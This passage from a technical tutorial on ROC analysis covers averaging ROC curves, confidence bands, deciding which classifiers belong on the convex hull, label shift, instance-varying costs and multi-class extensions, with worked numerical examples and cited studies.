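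One threshold gives the point (0.12, 0.91) on the first dataset and (0.45, 0.84) on the second. A stricter threshold on the second would bring its FPR down to 0.12 and its TPR to 0.45. Three methods of averaging then give three different points:

| Method | What stays fixed | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all the cases | Threshold | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Threshold averaging | Threshold | 0.285 | 0.875 |
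| Vertical averaging | FPR | 0.12 | 0.68 |

Pooling gives the first dataset twice the weight of the second because the first has twice as many cases. Threshold averaging weights them equally. Vertical averaging uses a separate threshold for each dataset and averages the TPRs at the same FPR. Horizontal averaging takes the mean FPR at each TPR, and diagonal averaging suits comparisons at a fixed ratio between the two error rates.

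The right averaging method depends on how people will use the classifier. Hogan and Adams recommend threshold averaging if one threshold will apply everywhere. If each dataset can have its own threshold, they recommend fixing whichever rate the user cares about and averaging the other. For example, a radiologist who must catch nearly all tumors would want the average FPR at a high TPR.

Choosing the wrong way to average ROC curves can hide a real difference between classifiers. In one simulation with 100 datasets, Hogan and Adams shifted all of a classifier's scores by a different random amount on each dataset. This left the vertical average about the same but changed the threshold average, because a given threshold no longer matched the same point on each dataset's ROC curve. In another simulation, they improved the separation between classes on some datasets while also shifting the scores.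 The vertical average improved, but the threshold average hardly changed.

In cross-validation, each fold has its own model, so scores from different folds often aren't comparable. Pooling the scores, or averaging the folds' ROC curves by threshold, can then make a learning method look much worse than it is. Software documentation is little help. Hogan and Adams found threshold averaging demonstrated for cross-validation in one popular package's documentation and vertical averaging in another's.

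A user who wants the lowest expected cost should average at each operating condition, which is easiest with cost curves. Hogan and Adams suggest a direction to average in when costs are known, but their method uses the point where the ROC curve crosses a fixed line from (0,1), and that point does not generally have the lowest expected cost.

The order of averaging the folds' curves and drawing the hull also affects the result. Averaging first lets some of the chance bumps cancel. Drawing a hull for each fold first keeps the lucky bumps from every fold, so with vertical averaging the result is never lower than the hull of the averaged curve, and is usually higher. With 100 positives and ten folds, each fold's hull would be based on only ten positives. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) warns that cross-validation can't generally give a reliable estimate of the hull, and treats costs calculated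 from the hull as an optimistic limit.

An averaged curve also describes the learning method rather than any one model. A researcher who trains a final model on all the data still has to measure that model's ROC points.

### Confidence bands

A confidence band is a region that should contain the whole true ROC curve with a stated probability. It has to be wider than confidence intervals for separate points, because the curve could fall outside it at any point. If ten independent intervals each have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Points on a curve are not independent, but the chance that all their intervals are right is still below 95%. Macskassy and Provost (2004), in *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves*, found that bands made by joining intervals from vertical or threshold averaging were too narrow.

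Macskassy, Provost and Rosset (2005), in *ROC Confidence Bands*, compared three methods from medical statistics:

- **Joint regions** put a rectangle of the same size around every point, using standard limits on how far a sample's distribution can stray from the true one.
- **Working-Hotelling bands** fit a smooth curve by assuming that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution.
- **Fixed-width bands** shift the whole measured curve up and left for one edge, and down and right for the other. The bootstrap sets the distance, so that 90% of resampled curves stay entirely inside a 90% band.

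The first experiment used normally distributed scores, so the true curves were known. It covered seven degrees of separation between the classes, with AUCs from 0.62 to 0.98, and samples of 25 to 10,000 cases. For each combination, 1,000 bands were generated and checked for whether they contained the true curve. The joint regions were nearly always too wide. The Working-Hotelling bands failed badly near an FPR of zero, even though the scores were normally distributed, as the method assumes. The fixed-width bands came closest to containing the true curve 90% of the time, except with very small samples or with large samples and a low AUC.

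The true curve is unknown for real data, so Macskassy and colleagues tested whether the bands contained curves from further samples of the same size. They widened the fixed-width bands by a factor of √2 because the new curve and the curve used to make the band both vary around the true one, and the difference between two independent measurements has twice the variance of one.

Macskassy and colleagues tested bands intended to contain 90% of new ROC curves, using five learning methods on ten large datasets. Across nine of the datasets, the bands contained 85% of new curves when the models had 100 training cases and 87% when they had 2,500. Coverage was worse with test samples of 10,000, at 75% and 85%. On the tenth dataset, Letter-A, the task is to recognize the letter A, and only about 4% of cases are positive. For many combinations of method and sample size, the bands there contained none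 of the new curves. The researchers tentatively blamed the small number of positives.

Fixed-width bands are too wide at the ends of the ROC curve, and new curves that fall outside them usually do so in the middle. The bands are therefore least informative at the left end, where users most need a precise estimate when positives are rare.

Zheng, Yang and Song (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Classification Performance*, object that bootstrap bands often lack guarantees and are too narrow for poor models. To get stronger guarantees, they calculate an interval for each test case's score from the errors on a separate set of cases, then combine the intervals into a band. This band is meant to cover the curve that someone who knew each case's true probability would get. A poor model can therefore have a wide band even with plenty of test data, so the band is less useful for judging whether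 the model's measured points would be similar on new data.

Shi and colleagues derived a band that is valid for any sample size if the best decision rules have a simple enough form. The band's lower limit on performance holds even without that condition. However, the band is very wide. With 10,000 cases of each class and 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of about 0.08 around a rate of 0.5, where the standard error is only 0.005.

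### Sorting classifiers into on, off and undecided

Separate bands don't show whether a classifier belongs on the hull, because they ignore shared mistakes. It is better to test the differences directly, with the following procedure:

1. Draw a provisional hull from one set of cases. For each corner, choose an m well inside the range where it is cheapest. For every other classifier, note which edge is above it.
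2. Run all the classifiers on a fresh set, keeping every label.
3. For each corner, calculate its lead in TPR − m × FPR over each rival, including the two trivial policies. If every lead is more than two standard errors, the classifier is securely on the hull.
4. For each of the others, calculate its vertical distance below the line through the two ends of the edge noted in step 1. If this is more than two standard errors, the classifier is securely off.
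5. Treat the rest as undecided.

The standard bootstrap can supply the standard errors, because the rivals and edges are already fixed and the calculation involves no maximum. The rule should be stricter when there are many classifiers. For 100 classifiers, requiring about 3.3 standard errors keeps the chance of any false conclusion to roughly 5%.

Suppose the fresh set has 100 positives and 900 negatives, and the five classifiers have their usual rates. Suppose also that K flags everything J flags, L flags everything K flags, and Q flags everything L flags, while M's mistakes are unrelated to the others'. For each classifier, the table gives the comparison with the fewest standard errors.

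| Classifier | Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | Lead over never alarming at m = 5 | 0.25 | 0.062 | On |
| L | Lead over M at m = 1 | 0.15 | 0.062 | On |
| Q | Lead over L at m = 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.036 | On, narrowly |
| K | Distance below the line from J to L | 0.05 | 0.025 | Undecided |
| M | Distance below the line from L to Q | 0.10 | 0.054 | Undecided |

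K is right at the limit of two standard errors. L dominates M on the measured rates, but whether M is off the hull is still undecided because their mistakes are unrelated, which makes the comparison less precise. Four times as many cases of each class would halve the standard errors and, if the rates stayed the same, put both K and M clearly off the hull.

The user may not need to wait for that. Shifting K by two standard errors in its favor would only bring it up to the line from J to L, and the same shift for M would put it less than 0.01 above the line from L to Q. Discarding both would probably raise the user's cost by less than 1% of the cost of never raising an alarm. But if K, J and L had been tested on separate cases, K could plausibly be 0.08 above the line from J to L, and a user whose m might be near 2 should keep it.

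## What if the population changes, errors of one kind differ in cost, or there are more than two classes?

A larger test set gives more precise rates, but only for the population the cases came from. The hull method assumes that each classifier keeps the same TPR and FPR when the class proportions change. It also assumes that there are two classes, with one cost shared by all false positives and one shared by all false negatives.

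### When do the two rates stay fixed?

Suppose the share of positives rises from 10% to 20%. A classifier's TPR stays the same if the new positives resemble the old ones, and its FPR stays the same if the new negatives resemble the old ones. A change in class proportions that leaves the distribution of features within each class the same is called label shift (Lecestre, 2025, *Robust Label Shift Quantification*). Researchers also create label shift when they add or remove cases of one class at random, as *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) points out.

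Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that a classifier's true and false positive rates may shift when real class proportions change, either because the features cause the class or because a class contains subclasses that grow at different speeds.

Their example of the first problem is a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and he or she has no other commitments. The share of golfing days can't change unless the weather or the commitments do. To see how this affects the rates, suppose the commitments are independent of the weather, and a classifier that knows only the weather predicts golf on every pleasant day.

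| | Pleasant days | Free days | Days with golf | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% | 25% | 1 | 0.33 |
| Better weather | 80% | 50% | 40% | 1 | 0.67 |
| Fewer commitments | 50% | 80% | 40% | 1 | 0.17 |

In both of the lower rows, golf becomes more common by the same amount, but the FPR doubles in one and halves in the other, so the new class proportions alone are not enough to predict the FPR. When the weather improves, the classifier's precision stays at 50%, because the golfer is still free on half of the pleasant days. This is the reverse of the breast cancer example, where precision changed and the FPR didn't.

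In *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, Fawcett and Flach (2005) accept this point for problems where the features cause the class, but reply that in many others the class causes the features. An infection, for example, causes fever, coughing and weakness. As it spreads, more people have these symptoms, but an infected person is as likely to have a fever as before unless the organism mutates. Their other example is a factory that coats fluorescent tubes with hot vapor. As the heating elements age, they fail to heat the vapor properly more often, so defective tubes become more common but look the same as before.

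Fawcett and Flach also point out that class proportions are sometimes unknown but fixed. A researcher might collect 500 days when a golfer played and 500 when they didn't, without knowing how often the golfer plays. The rates measured on those days apply whatever the true proportion is, even though the weather causes the golf.

The direction of cause and effect is a useful guide, but it doesn't guarantee fixed rates. During a winter epidemic, other illnesses may give more uninfected people a cough, which would raise the FPR of a classifier that relies on coughing. This is Webb and Ting's second problem, and Fawcett and Flach concede it. Their example is phone fraud, the application that led to the hull method. Legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone only for emergencies, and thieves also vary. If some of these groups grow faster than others, both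 rates can change, even though the class causes the features.

The two sides therefore largely agree about when the assumption is reasonable. Neither settles how often it holds in practice. Fawcett and Flach say it is impossible to state which direction of causation is more common in machine learning problems.

### A change in the mix of positives

Suppose the positives in the running example are two kinds of phone fraud, cloned phones and accounts opened under false names. L catches 90% of the first kind and 40% of the second. If 80% of frauds are cloned phones, L's TPR is (0.8 × 0.90) + (0.2 × 0.40) = 0.80, the same as before. The table shows what happens as false-name accounts make up a larger share of frauds, assuming the other four classifiers' rates don't change.

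| Cloned phones : false names | L's TPR | L is cheapest for m |
|---|---|---|
| 80:20 | 0.80 | 2 to 0.5 |
| 60:40 | 0.70 | 1.33 to 0.83 |
| 50:50 | 0.65 | only ties, at 1 |
| 40:60 | 0.60 | never |

At L's FPR of 0.20, the line from J to Q reaches a TPR of 0.65, so L leaves the hull once false names make up more than half of the frauds.

This can happen even if the total amount of fraud stays the same. With 100 positives, 9,900 negatives and a miss that costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, L's total cost rises from 3,980 to 5,980 when the mix goes from 80:20 to 40:60. The other four classifiers still cost between 5,450 and 5,495, so L goes from the cheapest of the five to the most expensive. Because m stays at 0.99, a user who watched only the costs and class proportions would see no reason to switch.

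A new kind of fraud would probably affect the other classifiers as well. Suppose J catches 60% of cloned phones and 10% of false names, so its TPR falls from 0.50 to 0.30 when L's falls to 0.60. If the user has kept only J, L and Q, and Q's rates are unchanged, L stays on the hull. But if K catches 55% of each kind, it would have the lowest cost of the five for any m between 1 and 5, and a user who had discarded it under the old mix could no longer use it.

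We can guard against this by giving each kind of positive its own TPR and plotting the classifiers in three dimensions, with axes for the FPR, the TPR on cloned phones and the TPR on false names. Expected cost is still a weighted sum of the rates, so the two-class proof still applies, and the corners of the three-dimensional hull are the classifiers that could have the lowest expected cost under some mix. K would be one of them. The method works only if someone has recorded the kind of each positive in the test set, and it can't help with a kind of fraud that nobody has seen yet.

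### Testing the assumption

Webb and Ting advise researchers to test whether the rates stay fixed. Fawcett and Flach agree, but their reply doesn't describe a test. The most direct test is to run the same classifier on labeled cases from two periods or places with different class proportions and compare the rates. If L catches 80 of 100 positives in the first sample and 60 of 100 in the second, the difference of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 25 positives in the second sample, the standard error would be about 0.11, and the same drop would be inconclusive.

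The two samples have to come from a real change in the population. Duplicating the negatives in a test set, or dropping some of the positives at random, doesn't change the mix of cases within each class, so the true and false positive rates will stay the same, apart from sampling error, even if they would change in use.

The classifier should also stay the same throughout the test. If its developers keep retraining it on recent cases, the retraining may make its TPR rise and fall with the share of positives. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) warns that retraining can cause this correlation even when the TPR does not itself depend on the class proportions.

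New labels are often slow or expensive to get, but unlabeled cases can also give a warning. The share of cases that a classifier flags is (share of positives × TPR) + (share of negatives × FPR). If the rates have not changed, we can rearrange this to estimate the new share of positives:

share of positives = (share flagged − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

If the old rates still hold, every classifier should give about the same estimate of the proportion of positives. Suppose 20% of cases are now positive, L's TPR has fallen to 0.60, and J and Q are unchanged. J flags 14% of cases, L flags 28% and Q flags 59%. Using the old rates, J and Q both give an estimate of 20%, but L gives 13%. At least one classifier's rates must have changed, although the estimates alone don't prove that it was L's. A small disagreement could come from sampling error in the old rates, and agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement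 because all the rates might have changed together.

If the rates do hold, the old test set can still be used. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the old results by reweighting the cases. It multiplies the weight of each positive by the new share of positives divided by their share in the test set, and does the same for the negatives. If half of the test cases are positive but only 10% of cases in use will be, each positive counts as 0.2 of a case and each negative as 1.8. Reweighting ranks classifiers by expected cost in the same order as recalculating m does. It also assumes that the rates hold, so it can't correct for a change within a class.

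Flores and colleagues use a similar reweighting for medical models and show that AUC can be read as an average accuracy over many possible class proportions. For a calibrated model, those proportions come from the model's own scores. Two models' AUCs can therefore average over different populations, which is similar to Hand's objection about error costs.

A change in class proportions can also mislead researchers who compare models at a fixed threshold. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* describes such a case from its experiments.

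In this 2026 paper, models predicted heart disease and diabetes in a new population where positives were more common than in the original one. With every threshold at 0.5, the new method's F1 on diabetes was 0.089 higher than the baseline's, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The gain vanished when the baseline's threshold was chosen using the original data. The new method did not improve AUC. The apparent gain came from differences in how many cases the models labeled positive at 0.5, so the paper recommends choosing a threshold for every model, including the baselines, before comparing them.

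### Costs that vary from case to case

The formula for m uses a single cost for every miss, but in the phone fraud study a miss cost 40 cents for each minute of fraudulent calls, so some misses cost far more than others. Using the average cost is accurate if the positives a classifier misses are typical of all positives, but can be badly wrong otherwise.

Suppose there are 100 frauds, of which 90 would cost 10 dollars each if missed and 10 would cost 410 dollars each, an average of 50 dollars. As before, J misses 50 frauds and L misses 20, but J is better at catching the large ones.

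| | Small frauds missed | Large frauds missed | Estimate from the average cost | True cost of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 49 | 1 | 2,500 | 900 |
| L | 14 | 6 | 1,000 | 2,600 |

Provost and Fawcett suggest duplicating each case in proportion to its cost or, equivalently, changing how we count. Here we would count dollars instead of frauds. The weighted TPR, the share of potential losses that a classifier prevents, is 0.82 for J and 0.48 for L. If all false alarms cost the same, the FPRs are still 0.05 and 0.20, so J now dominates L.

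The slope also needs a new definition:

m = cost of a false alarm on every negative ÷ cost of missing every positive

The total cost is still a weighted sum of two rates, so the rest of the hull method works as before. *ROC graphs with instance-varying costs* (Fawcett, 2006) also adapts ROC graphs to errors whose costs differ from case to case.

Average costs may often be good enough. Lombardo and colleagues simulated predictions about which customers would leave a phone company and which borrowers would default. They ranked the sets of predictions by average costs and again by the true cost of each error, and the two rankings agreed closely in almost every setting. They diverged when about 2% of customers or fewer brought in 60% or more of the revenue. But the simulation chose at random which customers to label positive, so the errors were not systematically related to the costs, which favors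 the averages. A real classifier that tends to miss expensive cases, as L does here, could make the rankings diverge at much less extreme costs.

A classifier's chance of making a mistake on an example is often related to how much that mistake would cost. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) weighted mistakes about toxic online comments by how far human raters had agreed. A mistake on a comment that ten raters had agreed on counted about seven times as much as one on a comment that had split them six to four. A simple text classifier got 5.3% of the comments wrong, but those mistakes made up only 1.8% of the total possible cost, because most were on comments that had also divided the raters. A fine-tuned language model looked better by error rate, at 4.7%, but its mistakes also made up 1.8% of the total possible cost.

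When cases are weighted by cost, a few expensive ones can dominate the result. The ten large frauds above account for 82% of the potential losses, so the weighted TPR is only about as precise as one from 15 equally costly frauds. If each large fraud is copied 41 times, a confidence interval that treats the copies as independent cases would be far too narrow.

The weights also fix the cost of each case relative to others in its class. If all misses become twice as expensive, only m changes. If only large frauds become more expensive, the points move and we have to recalculate them. In some problems, the cost of one error depends on the classifier's other decisions. For example, missing a day of fraud matters less if the detector catches the thief the next morning.

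Weighting the test cases doesn't make a classifier take costs into account. If a false alarm costs 5 dollars, a 5% chance of a 410-dollar fraud justifies an alarm, because the expected loss from ignoring the case is 20.50 dollars and the expected cost of a false alarm is 4.75. A 30% chance of a 10-dollar fraud doesn't justify one, because the expected loss is 3 dollars and the expected cost of a false alarm is 3.50. A single threshold on the probability of fraud can't make both decisions correctly. If the user knows the amount at stake in advance, ranking cases by the ratio of these two expected costs and drawing the weighted ROC curve for that ranking is better.

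Kang and Mussmann tried several ways of giving expensive cases more weight in training, including copying them and training only on the most expensive ones, and found inconsistent benefits.

### More than two classes

With k classes, a case from each class can get any of k − 1 wrong labels, so there are k × (k − 1) error rates. For two classes, these are the FPR and the miss rate. For three, there are six. Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Salido (2003), in *Volume Under the ROC Surface for Multi-class Problems*, give an example with classes a, b and c:

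| Predicted | Actual a | Actual b | Actual c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| b | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 40 |

We calculate each error rate by dividing the error count by its column total. This classifier never mislabels a case of class a. It labels 2 of the 34 cases of class b as a and another 2 as c, and it labels 3 of the 46 cases of class c as a and another 3 as b. Its six error rates are therefore 0, 0, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.07, which are its coordinates in a six-dimensional space.

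Srinivasan (1999), in *Note on the location of optimal classifiers in n-dimensional ROC space*, extended the hull to this space and found that the optimal classifiers still lie on it. As with two classes, this is because expected cost is a weighted sum of the error rates, where each weight is the actual class's share of cases multiplied by the cost of that error. Classifiers with the same expected cost lie on a hyperplane (a flat surface) instead of a line, and the lowest cost is always at a corner of the hull.

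With more than two classes, the single number m is no longer enough to describe an operating condition. Three classes have six weights, and since only their ratios matter, the user has to specify five numbers. Costs and class proportions are also no longer interchangeable. Doubling the number of cases in class a has the same effect on the ranking as doubling the cost of both errors on class a. But if only one of those errors becomes more expensive, no change in the class proportions has the same effect.

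Computing the hull soon becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Ferri and colleagues give the running time of the best algorithm for N classifiers in d dimensions as roughly N log N + N^(d/2). The table shows N^(d/2) for 20 classifiers.

| Classes | Error rates (d) | 20^(d/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 6 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 12 | 64 million |
| 10 | 90 | about 3.5 × 10^58 |

A user who only wants to know which classifiers to keep can avoid this calculation by solving a linear program for each one. This is an optimization problem that computers solve quickly, and it checks whether any set of weights gives the classifier a lower cost than all the others. A harder problem is that the answer may not be much use. Each additional weight gives a classifier another way to have the lowest cost, so the hull tends to eliminate fewer of them. The user also can't view a six-dimensional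 graph. With ten classes, the user would have to put limits on 89 ratios to narrow the choice, and many of the 90 error rates would be based on only a handful of mistakes.

Even a single scoring model is hard to adjust when there are more than two classes. With two, the user can try every threshold on a set of labeled cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. When there are more classes, the model gives each case a score for every class, and the user can multiply each class's scores by a weight before picking the highest. Suppose a case scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes. The model would normally predict the first class, but if the third has a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, the third class's score rises to 0.6 and the model predicts that class instead.

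Bourke, Deng and colleagues (2008), in *On reoptimizing multi-class classifiers*, studied how to find the best weights when costs change and retraining is impossible, for instance because the original data are no longer available. They proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is sure to solve it quickly as the number of classes grows. For a fixed number of classes, they found an exact algorithm that is manageable in theory, because its running time grows only as a power of the number of cases.

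In their experiments, simple approximate methods did better than more sophisticated ones. One of the best, by Lachiche and Flach, sets the weights one class at a time. It gives the first class a weight of 1, tries every weight for the second class that would change a prediction, keeps the best, then does the same for the third. This doesn't guarantee the best overall combination, but it improved the original classifiers about as much as the other two leading methods, and the improvement carried over to new cases.

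If the cost of an error depends only on the true class, and not on which wrong label the case gets, the user needs just one miss rate per class. This reduces the number of dimensions from six to three for three classes, and from 90 to 10 for ten classes.

Another shortcut is to treat one class as positive and merge all the others into a single negative class, which restores the ordinary two-dimensional hull. But the merged classes are subclasses of the negative class, so Webb and Ting's second problem returns. In an example from *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, half of all cases belong to class A. The classifier has a TPR of 0.75 for A, and it mislabels a quarter of class C as A but none of class B. When B and C are equally common, the FPR for A is 0.125. If C becomes three times as common as B, the FPR rises to about 0.19 and precision falls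 from 86% to 80%, although A's TPR and its share of cases stay the same.
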